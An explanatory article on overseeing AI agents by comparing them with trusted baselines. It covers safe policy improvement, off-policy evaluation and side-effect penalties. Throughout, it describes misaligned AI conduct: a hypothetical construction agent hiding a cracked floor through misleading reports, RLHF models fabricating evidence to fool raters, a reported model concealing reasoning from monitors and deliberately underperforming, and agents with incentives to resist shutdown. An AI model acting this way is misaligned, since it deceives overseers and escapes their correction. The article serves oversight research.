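# Supervising an AI whose strategy the overseer cannot follow, by comparing it with a trusted baseline

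## The problem of judging a strategy one cannot follow

Comparison with a trusted baseline is a way to supervise an AI system whose strategy the supervisor cannot follow. A supervisor ordinarily looks at what a system does and rates it as good or bad. This gets hard once the system is much better at the task than the supervisor, who may be unable to tell whether a strange move is brilliant or harmful. Some researchers have therefore proposed asking only whether the system does at least as well as a person or program already trusted with the job. Many of the proposals come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a score and shifts toward whatever scored well.

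### An agent with a project to run

Suppose an AI agent manages the building of a warehouse for a client over eighteen months, ordering materials, hiring subcontractors and reporting on progress. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in each situation (called a *state*). The *overseer* is the person, group or weaker system that judges the agent and supplies its training signal or sets its limits. Here, the overseer is the firm that runs the agent. The client rates the project from 0 to 10 at the end of every month, and the firm trains the agent on those ratings. Each rating is a *reward*, a number that scores what the agent did in a given state.

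The *value* of a state is the total reward to expect from there on if the agent keeps to its policy. For the state $s_i$ at step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps,

$$v(s_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $a_j$ is the action at step $j$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the standard objective, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, write out, training pushes the agent toward the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. An action that earns nothing today can win on the strength of the states it leads to, and this is how an agent comes to have long plans at all.

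Training on later ratings can also teach an agent bad strategies. Suppose that in the second month the agent can either commission a survey of the ground or talk the client into accepting written reports in place of site visits. The survey annoys the client and lowers that month's rating by 2 points, but it finds a weakness that would otherwise crack the floor and lower the rating by 4 points in each of six later months. Switching to written reports doesn't lower the rating at all. The floor cracks, but the ratings stay up for those six months because the client never sees it. With $\gamma = 1$, the survey earns $6 \times 4 - 2 = 22$ points more than doing neither, and the switch to written reports earns 24 more, so training on the ratings favours the reports.

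The arithmetic is sound, but the rating is only a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that training optimizes in place of what people want, which here is a warehouse with a good floor. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. The last condition matters because a client who receives a cheerful report is happy until they discover that the floor is cracked. Real systems do simpler versions of this. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models that learn from people's ratings to tell users what they likely want to hear.

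Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching, which means changing the reward once somebody notices the bad behaviour, so that it is no longer rewarded. The warehouse trick is harder to notice than flattery because it is multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a reward that none of them would earn alone. Here the steps are the switch to reports and then a report that leaves out the crack.

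### Move 37

A move can be good even when observers cannot understand it. The usual example comes from March 2016, when DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best professionals, four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, and that AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

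People could tell that the plan had worked without following it, because Go gives a single reward at the end for winning or losing, and winning is exactly what the player is after. Farquhar and colleagues argue that we can say Move 37 was very good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The same is true of chess, but not of a conversation with a customer or an eighteen-month construction project.

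When the score is a proxy, a high score for a baffling strategy has two possible explanations. The strategy may be a good one that people had never found, or it may be a bad one that took the agent into situations so unlike those the designers had in mind that the reward was wrong there. Farquhar and colleagues add that one cannot in general count on people to notice that both explanations are possible, let alone to work out which is right. If the warehouse agent starts paying its subcontractors on a bizarre schedule and the ratings rise, the firm still doesn't know whether the schedule is good.

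A simple rule of rejecting whatever people would almost never do would also reject some excellent moves, as AlphaGo shows. The figure of 1 in 10,000 came from the part of AlphaGo that DeepMind had first trained to predict human play, on about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. On its own, according to Dean, this part won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program. It then played over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and afterwards it won 85%. Much of its strength came after it stopped merely copying people. People also make rare and excellent moves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee Sedol's Move 78 in the fourth game, the one he won.

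AlphaGo also illustrates that a position's value always depends on the policy used to play from it. DeepMind could not compute a position's prospects under perfect play, so it trained a network to predict how often the self-play policy would win from that position when it played both sides. The same position may be winning for AlphaGo but lost for a club player who takes over.

### Helping the overseer, or asking the overseer for less

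Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs.

Much of the work on this problem tries to help the overseer understand more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the flaws in the other's case. In assisted critique, AI systems help a person find the faults in a piece of work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed a recursive form of this, in which the agents from one round of training help the user evaluate the agents of the next. Decomposition splits a question that is too large to judge into smaller parts that the overseer can judge. Farquhar and colleagues compare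 the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight, and describe scalable oversight as the attempt to widen it. An overseer who compares the agent with a *baseline* can leave the spotlight as it is. They pick a trusted policy, such as a human at work, an earlier model or doing nothing, and ask only whether the agent does at least as well. The firm needs to know whether the client is worse off than with the human manager it would otherwise have sent, not why the agent ordered its steel in March.

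Helping the overseer works up to a point. Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable chat assistant for two sets of hard questions, one of them on long passages with too little time to read them. People with the assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. It is less clear how much such help improves oversight as the gap in ability widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had weaker language models guard against stronger ones in four games and rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a deficit of 400 points means winning about one game in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if trusted models vetted stronger ones, which would vet stronger ones still. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for a game in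 which one model hides a fault in a program and the other has to spot it, and 9.4% for a role-played escape from a laboratory. The rates fell further for larger gaps. These are toy contests, and the hidden faults were often obvious to humans, so the percentages do not carry over to a real laboratory or building site. The differences between the games are perhaps more useful, because they suggest that success depends heavily on the kind of task the overseer has to judge.

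### Outputs that do not show how they came about

An overseer may not be safe even if it is smarter than the AI it supervises, because of the *informed oversight problem*. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, deliberately pairs a weak agent A with a strong overseer B. A produces an output $y$, and B, who cares about some quantity $U(y)$, gives it a reward $B(y)$. This reward works if $B(y)$ estimates $U(y)$ so well that A can see no way in which the two differ. But A had thoughts while producing $y$ that B never had, so A may know things about $y$ that B does not.

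A partial Sudoku solution illustrates the problem. Suppose A solves the whole puzzle but shows B only a few of the numbers. B is better at Sudoku than A, but if the puzzle has many solutions, most of the ones B finds will not match A's numbers, and B cannot tell whether those numbers belong to any full solution.

The cleaner example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. A standard one is SHA-256, written $O$ here, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose B wants strings of the form $O(111x)$, made by putting three ones in front of some $x$ and applying the function. A can easily produce one by picking an $x$ and computing $O(111x)$. B sees only 256 bits that look like noise. To check whether they have this form, B would have to invert the function, and better judgement would not help B do that. B therefore has no good way to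 reward A for doing the right thing.

This case has a remedy, since A can hand over its $x$ and B can check it with one computation. jessicat then reverses the example so that B wants strings that are *not* $O(111x)$ for any short $x$. An honest agent flips coins and reports the result, while a dishonest one picks a short $x$ and reports $O(111x)$. Both outputs look like noise, and the honest agent has nothing to hand over. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that there is no short proof that such an output is good, only a proof that it is bad, and the dishonest agent who holds that proof has every reason to withhold it. The same problem arises in the warehouse when the agent submits a list of subcontractors, which it may have chosen on merit or in return for a later favour. The list looks the same either way, and no document could show that there is no side deal.

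B could look at A's thinking as well as its output. jessicat considered this in 2016 and objected that B would have to understand something of how A's mind is built. Language models have since made this look easier, because many write out their reasoning in ordinary words, a *chain of thought*, before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this an opportunity for oversight, though it is imperfect and might not last.

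Evidence from 2026 supports this worry. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's monitorability, roughly how reliably a monitor can catch misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, had decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without being detected. OpenAI cautioned that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. On OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did, and the company saw no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. The findings are therefore much stronger evidence of what such a model can conceal than of what it does conceal.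 In December, the British government's AI Security Institute also reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the models it tests before release.

That strengthens the case for methods that do not depend on following the agent's reasoning, but these methods still face the informed oversight problem. The overseer can compare the agent with the baseline only on things they measure, so if the harm in an output never affects those things, the agent will seem to do as well as the baseline while doing worse.

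### Three choices

Every method of this kind has to settle which baseline to use, what to compare, and who does the measuring.

The baseline for the warehouse might be the human manager, last year's version of the agent, or leaving the site alone. The choice can change the verdict, since an agent that puts up a mediocre building does better than leaving the site empty but worse than a competent manager. Doing nothing can also be less safe than it sounds. When the roof is half on and a storm is coming, it is among the worst things a manager could do.

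The firm can wait for the *outcome* of the whole task and compare the finished warehouse with the one the human manager would have delivered. That second warehouse will never exist, so someone has to estimate how it would have turned out. The firm can instead judge a *segment*, a short stretch of behaviour such as a single order of steel, by asking whether the project would be in at least as good a position if the human manager took over the next morning. A brilliant opening that only the agent could finish would then get little credit. A third option is to compare *action probabilities* by asking how likely the human manager would have been to place that order. Quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the top fraction of the actions a baseline might take, use such probabilities. Move 37 would fail a strict version of this test, because the chance of a human playing it was put at 1 in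 10,000.

The client, the firm's own inspectors, an instrument on the site or another AI system can do the measuring. The most important consideration is whether the agent can influence the measurement. If the client bases its ratings on reports that the agent writes, the agent can outscore any human manager on paper, and the comparison will leave out the floor that nobody surveyed.

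## Comparing whole outcomes with what the baseline would have achieved

The simplest comparison lets the agent finish, measures the outcome, and subtracts the outcome that the baseline would have got on the same task. For task $i$, let $Y_i(\pi)$ be the outcome if the agent's policy $\pi$ does the work, and $Y_i(b)$ the outcome if the baseline $b$ does it. The overseer wants to know

$$\Delta_i = Y_i(\pi) - Y_i(b).$$

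Once the agent has built the warehouse, the firm's inspectors can score it, and that score is $Y_i(\pi)$. The firm can only estimate the other term, the *counterfactual outcome*.

### Running both policies

This comparison is easy in a simulator. The firm starts the agent and the baseline from the same state, gives both the same storms and late deliveries, and subtracts one result from the other. Using the same events for both also reduces the number of runs needed. If outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$ under either policy, and paired runs have correlation $\rho$, the difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.8, the firm needs a fifth as many runs as it would if the two policies faced unrelated projects.

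However, the simulator must be accurate in the situations the agent creates. This is easy in Go, because a program can apply the rules exactly. A simulated building site includes only what its programmers thought of, so an agent with a bizarre payment schedule may do very well in simulation because the simulated subcontractors cannot walk off the job, as real ones might.

With real tasks, the firm can flip a coin to decide whether each one goes to the agent or the baseline. This makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, so the baseline's average result on its own tasks estimates what it would have achieved on the agent's. If managers assigned the tasks instead, they might give the agent the easy ones, and the comparison would be biased in its favor.

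Random assignment lets us estimate only the average of the $\Delta_i$, not the difference for a particular warehouse. An agent that does slightly better than the human manager on nine projects and much worse on the tenth can equal the manager's average performance. The groups also must not affect each other's results. If the agent outbids the human managers for the best electricians in the region, their projects suffer, and the agent looks better partly because it has made the baseline worse.

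### Two sample sizes

Suppose the firm will accept an agent as long as it is at most 0.1 standard deviations worse than the baseline. It wants at most a 5% chance of accepting an agent that is exactly that much worse, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is truly as good as the baseline. The standard formula gives the number of tasks for each of the two groups:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}240.$$

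The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 80%. The two groups together need about 2,480 tasks. Halving the margin to 0.05 quadruples the number per group, to about 4,950. A better agent needs fewer tasks, about 310 per group if it is really 0.1 standard deviations above the baseline.

These numbers are manageable for customer enquiries or small programming jobs, but a firm that builds a dozen warehouses a year would need about two centuries to reach them.

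Rare disasters need a separate calculation. If each run has an independent probability $p$ of catastrophe, the chance of $n$ runs in a row without one is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 3,000, this is about 5%. So after 3,000 clean runs, the firm can conclude with the usual 95% confidence only that the rate is below one in a thousand. An agent with a rate just under that could still cause nearly a hundred catastrophes in its next 100,000 tasks. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the firm would need about three million clean runs.

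The test of averages doesn't fill this gap. A catastrophe might happen once in a thousand tasks and make the result worse by 50 standard deviations of ordinary results. It would lower the average by 0.05 standard deviations, which is within the firm's margin, and there is a 29% chance that it would never occur in the agent's 1,240 tasks.

### Estimating the missing outcome from records

Random assignment also means giving an agent real work before anyone knows whether it is good at it. *Off-policy evaluation* avoids this by using records of one policy's decisions and their results to estimate how another policy would perform. If the firm has years of records of what its human managers did and how their projects turned out, it can estimate the agent's performance by giving more weight to projects in which a manager acted as the agent would have.

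The usual method is *importance weighting*, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, set out for a run of $T$ steps. With $n$ recorded runs, and $R_i$ for the total reward of run $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat v(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the agent would take the recorded action in the recorded state, and $b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the same probability for the baseline. If the managers commissioned a ground survey in half of their projects and the agent would do so 90% of the time, each project with a survey gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each project without one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The firm can also exchange the roles and estimate from the agent's records what the baseline would have achieved, which is the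 missing counterfactual.

The estimate is right on average if the policy that produced the records had some chance of doing everything the other policy might do. This condition is hard to meet when the other policy is an agent with unfamiliar strategies. Records of human managers contain no information about a move that no manager would make. If managers would make a move once in 10,000 times, the figure AlphaGo's engineers gave for Move 37, a single record of it can carry a weight of 10,000 and dominate the estimate.

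Long tasks are worse because the ratios multiply. Suppose a project has fifty separate decisions like the survey, each contributing a factor of 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average weight is still 1. But a typical project, with 25 decisions of each kind, has a weight of $0.36^{25}$, or about 8 in a trillion. The average is 1 only because of projects with enormous weights, and these are so rare that the firm's records will almost certainly contain none.

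The variance of the weight in this example is $1.64^T - 1$, which is about 140 for ten decisions and 55 billion for fifty. Even if every project earned a reward of exactly 1, the firm would need about 14,000 recorded projects to estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.1 when each project has ten decisions, and 5.5 trillion when each has fifty.

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this pattern is general. Under fairly mild conditions, the weight shrinks toward zero like $e^{-cT}$, where $c$ measures how much the two policies differ, and the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with $T$.

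One partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it, since later decisions cannot have affected it. Another replaces the long product with a single ratio that compares how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there. Liu and colleagues showed that if this ratio stays within bounds, the variance grows at most with the square of $T$, which is a large improvement. But they assumed the exact ratio is known, and in practice it has to be estimated from data. They also constructed a two-step task in which each successive remedy raised the variance, from 0.23 to 0.27 to 0.32, so the advantage on long tasks isn't guaranteed on short ones.

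The firm could instead use its records to build a model of how building sites respond to decisions, and run the agent in the model. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combined this approach with bootstrapping to obtain an approximate lower bound on a policy's performance. Bootstrapping repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. Using a model avoids the long product of ratios, but the firm is again relying on a simulator, which may be wrong about situations the managers never encountered.

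### Accepting a policy only if it is probably no worse

In *safe policy improvement*, a new policy replaces the baseline only if these estimates give high confidence that it is no worse. Thomas and colleagues let the user choose a minimum level of performance, such as the baseline's own, and an error rate $\delta$. They call an algorithm safe if it returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most $\delta$.

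Their algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded runs into a training set and the rest into a test set. It searches the training set for a single candidate policy and uses the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use. The search must not use the test data, because each policy tested on it could pass by luck. Testing two policies on the same data could double the error rate, and testing thousands would make the test meaningless.

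A more conservative bound requires more data. The strictest version used a bound from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of weighted rewards. It needed 900 runs to find an improvement on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A version with a bootstrapped bound needed as few as 50 runs but relied on an approximation. With $\delta$ set to 5%, the algorithms wrongly accepted a policy in under 0.6% of trials on Mountain Car, and never did so in a small grid world or in a marketing task built on a large company's data.

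Those guarantees assume that the future resembles the records. They also cover only one acceptance at a time, so a firm that updates its agent every month takes the risk again with each update. The original paper put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. At $\delta$ = 5%, the limit reaches 100% after twenty updates and no longer guarantees anything. To hold the total at 5% over those twenty updates, the firm would have to use $\delta$ = 0.25% for each one and collect more data every time. Thomas noted that the true risk may be smaller than $k\delta$, but nobody can rely on that without a proof.

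*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) builds the caution into the policy itself. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. Where the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions looks best. Suppose the baseline is a manager who chooses among four suppliers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the records contain fewer than $N$ orders from each of the last two. SPIBB keeps those two at 0.2 and 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.7 to whichever of the first two has the better record.

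The paper proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal X|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{(estimated improvement)},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards, and $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ the numbers of states and actions. It is worth putting numbers into this. One of the paper's experiments used a grid of 25 states with 4 actions, a discount of 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. With $N$ = 20, one of the values Laroche and colleagues tried, and $\delta$ = 5%, the first term is about 128. A promise to fall short by no more than 128 is empty when no policy can score above 1. Bringing that term down to 0.1 would take more than 30 million observations of each action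 in each state.

The case for SPIBB therefore rests mostly on its good results in experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and trained a policy on each one with each method. In the grid, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6, ordinary training improved on the baseline on average. But it occasionally produced a terrible policy because it relied on an action that had worked only once or twice in the data. In the worst 1% of training runs, ranked by the resulting policy's average performance, SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in almost all settings, falling slightly below it when the dataset had only ten recorded runs and $N$ was low. This result is little evidence of how a good policy would perform on its worst 1% of tasks.

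Using human managers as the baseline raises another difficulty, because nobody knows the probability with which they take each action. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimated the baseline from the data and proved that a guarantee relative to the true baseline still holds. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the sharp threshold with a limit that tightens gradually as data become scarcer, which lets the new policy take somewhat more risk. Neither change helps much when an agent's best ideas are new. For example, if AlphaGo had been trained with SPIBB on records of human play, it would have played Move 37 about as often as a human does.

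### Whether people can judge finished work

Everything so far takes the score of a finished task as given. The score is often a person's opinion, and training an AI on such opinions can make them less accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small language models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly, usually through a second model that imitates their ratings. The two tasks were answering questions about long passages and writing programs. The researchers paid people to judge the models' work from before and after training on 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They ran two versions of the question-answering experiment, each with a different source of ratings.

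After training, people approved of the answers more often by 9.4 percentage points in one version and 6.0 in the other, and of the programs by 14.3 points. The share of correct work barely changed. The raters had simply become worse at spotting mistakes:

| Task | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
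| Questions, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. Wen and colleagues had simulated human ratings of programs by rewarding those that passed the two simplest tests, so the programming result partly reflects their choice of reward. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models did get better at the task and misled people far less often.

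This particularly distorts a comparison with a baseline, because the rater's mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose the agent and the baseline are each wrong on half of their tasks, and a rater approves all of the correct work, 41% of the baseline's wrong work and 65% of the agent's. The rater then approves about 71% of the baseline's tasks and 83% of the agent's, so the agent looks 12 points better even though both are right equally often. Raising the sample from 1,240 tasks to a million wouldn't correct this error, but it would make the firm more confident in the wrong answer.

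The obvious response is to give raters more time and better information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried one version of this in *RLHS*, by letting the rater see what happened next. A shopper who asks a chatbot about televisions and rates it on the spot is partly rating a prediction that the television will be what they wanted. The chatbot can improve that rating by making the shopper too optimistic. It has less room to do so if the shopper gives the rating in *hindsight*, after the television has arrived.

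The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. The researchers scored the customer's choice as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the customer's requirement. If the product was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. For training, they used a large language model to play the customer and a separate call to the same model to simulate the outcome, so that no real people made bad purchases. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so overselling a product could not improve it.

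With immediate ratings, one model got mostly top marks from its simulated customers but an average score of −0.71. With hindsight ratings, its average score was +0.18, or +0.12 when the researchers simulated the outcomes less accurately using the small chatbot's own model.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned half to a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained on hindsight ratings. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

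| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the choice made | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at the time, but the scores of the choices they made differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between the groups. Because that difference is so large, 100 people per group were enough, whereas a margin of 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,240 per group.

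The result is good evidence that late ratings are better than early ones when the rater learns the truth. In this study the rater needed to learn only one fact, whether the product met a stated requirement, and the researchers supplied it. A client inspecting a warehouse has thousands of facts to check and may never look under the floor. Waiting also doesn't help if the agent can tamper with what the client sees.

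### Harm that arrives after the verdict

Hindsight also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues calculated how much a rater can miss by looking only $N$ steps ahead. If $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a step, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}.$$

They present this as support for hindsight because the error falls exponentially as $N$ grows, but how fast it falls depends on $\gamma$. The largest possible difference between two policies is $(\bar r - \underline r)/(1-\gamma)$, and the rater may miss up to a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of it. For a client who discounts the future by 1% a month and judges the warehouse after eighteen months, that fraction is 83%. The client would have to wait about 25 years for it to fall to 5%. Most warehouses will have no hidden difference that large,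 but the client cannot rule one out from a rating at eighteen months.

Meanwhile the agent keeps working. Laroche and colleagues mention crop management and clinical tests, where assessing the outcome of a treatment can take several years, so a bad update may stay in force for a long time. Suppose the firm starts five warehouses a month with its new agent, each takes eighteen months to build, and the floors begin to crack two years after that. By the time the first crack appears, the firm has started about 210 warehouses in the same way. It will then have enough data for a quite accurate comparison with the human managers, but too late to change how it started those warehouses.

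The firm can at least pay to repair a cracked floor. If the agent has drained a wetland to make room for lorries, a test of finished outcomes may show that the human manager would have left the wetland alone. The firm can then withdraw the agent, but it cannot get the wetland back.

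## Penalties for departing from a default action

The firm could protect things like the wetland by penalising the agent for the changes it makes while it works. The designers pick a cautious default, such as doing nothing, and subtract from the agent's reward a penalty that grows with the difference between the actual world and the world the default would have produced. Researchers developed the idea to prevent *side effects*, the unwanted changes an agent makes because its reward doesn't account for them. Nobody could list every wetland, hedge and neighbour's wall in a reward, but a penalty on change in general might cover them all, and the firm can apply it without understanding the agent's plan.

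Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for a step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state that followed the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline state* that would have followed the default, $d$ measures the difference between the two, and $\beta$ sets the price. At the right price, an agent will walk around a vase that stands in its way, because the detour costs little, but will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The comparison is between states of the world, whereas methods that keep an agent statistically close to a baseline compare probabilities of actions.

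### Three versions of doing nothing

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent began, called the *starting-state baseline*. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a small grid that represents a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten, no action can restore the starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. Stopping something that other people or natural processes would have done anyway is called *interference*. The penalty was meant to prevent harm but caused it here, since an agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time.

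The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that world the customer eats the sushi too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes a different problem in a second grid, where a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for every further step with the vase intact. It therefore lifts the vase off, collects its points and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions in this way is called *offsetting*. The warehouse agent would have a similar reason to demolish the building once the client had given its last rating, because the plot would have stayed empty without the agent.

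*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its most recent action, and it is reset at every step. The agent then incurs a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, in the same step that earns the points. After that, the vase is safe whether or not the agent acts, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

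Resetting the baseline at each step makes it easy to miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the agent receives no penalty, because by then the vase would have broken even if the agent did nothing. Both groups therefore use *inaction rollouts*, which simulate doing nothing for several steps, once from the state after the action and once from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the simulation that starts after the action, so the agent is penalized as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

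Even with rollouts, a penalty can leave the agent with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home.

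Each baseline gives a bad incentive in one of the three examples:

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's dish | Rescues the vase | Closes the door |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase | Leaves the door open |

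An agent offsets when it undoes an effect of its own earlier action. Closing a door after a trip to the shop is wanted offsetting, while putting a vase back on the belt it was rescued from is unwanted. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains the difference by what the agent undoes. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, but keeping the vase intact was the purpose of taking it off the belt. Comparison with a baseline cannot distinguish the two cases, because the difference depends on why people set the task.

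One proposed remedy is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from putting the vase back may also be large enough to make it ignore other harm. Many tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that gets more reward for every further step has a reason to avoid being switched off. They call offsetting an unsolved problem.

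Krakovna and colleagues (2020) test for interference by setting the task reward to zero and asking whether the agent could still score better by departing from the default. If it could, the penalty or bonus itself gives the agent a reason to interfere. They designed a bonus for keeping future tasks achievable and proved that it passes this test in environments without randomness. The bonus counts a future task only to the extent that the agent could also have achieved it after following the default, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi for a later task.

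### How much a difference should cost

How the designers measure the difference from the baseline also matters. One option is to measure how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, but this gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In a third grid, a box blocks the agent's way. The short route pushes the box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside, where the agent can still move it. The agent cannot restore the exact starting position in either case, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore receive the same penalty, and the agent takes the short one.

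*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts everything else that the agent has put out of reach:

$$d(x;\, x') = \text{average over all states } y \text{ of } \max\big(R(x'; y) - R(x; y),\, 0\big).$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $x'$ is the baseline state, and $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. $R$ is $\gamma_r^N$ if the shortest route takes $N$ steps, where $\gamma_r$ is a number such as 0.99, and 0 if there is no route. The penalty is the average, over all states, of how much less reachable each state is from $x$ than from $x'$, with gains counted as zero. Pushing the box into the corner cuts off every state in which the box is somewhere else, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box aside.

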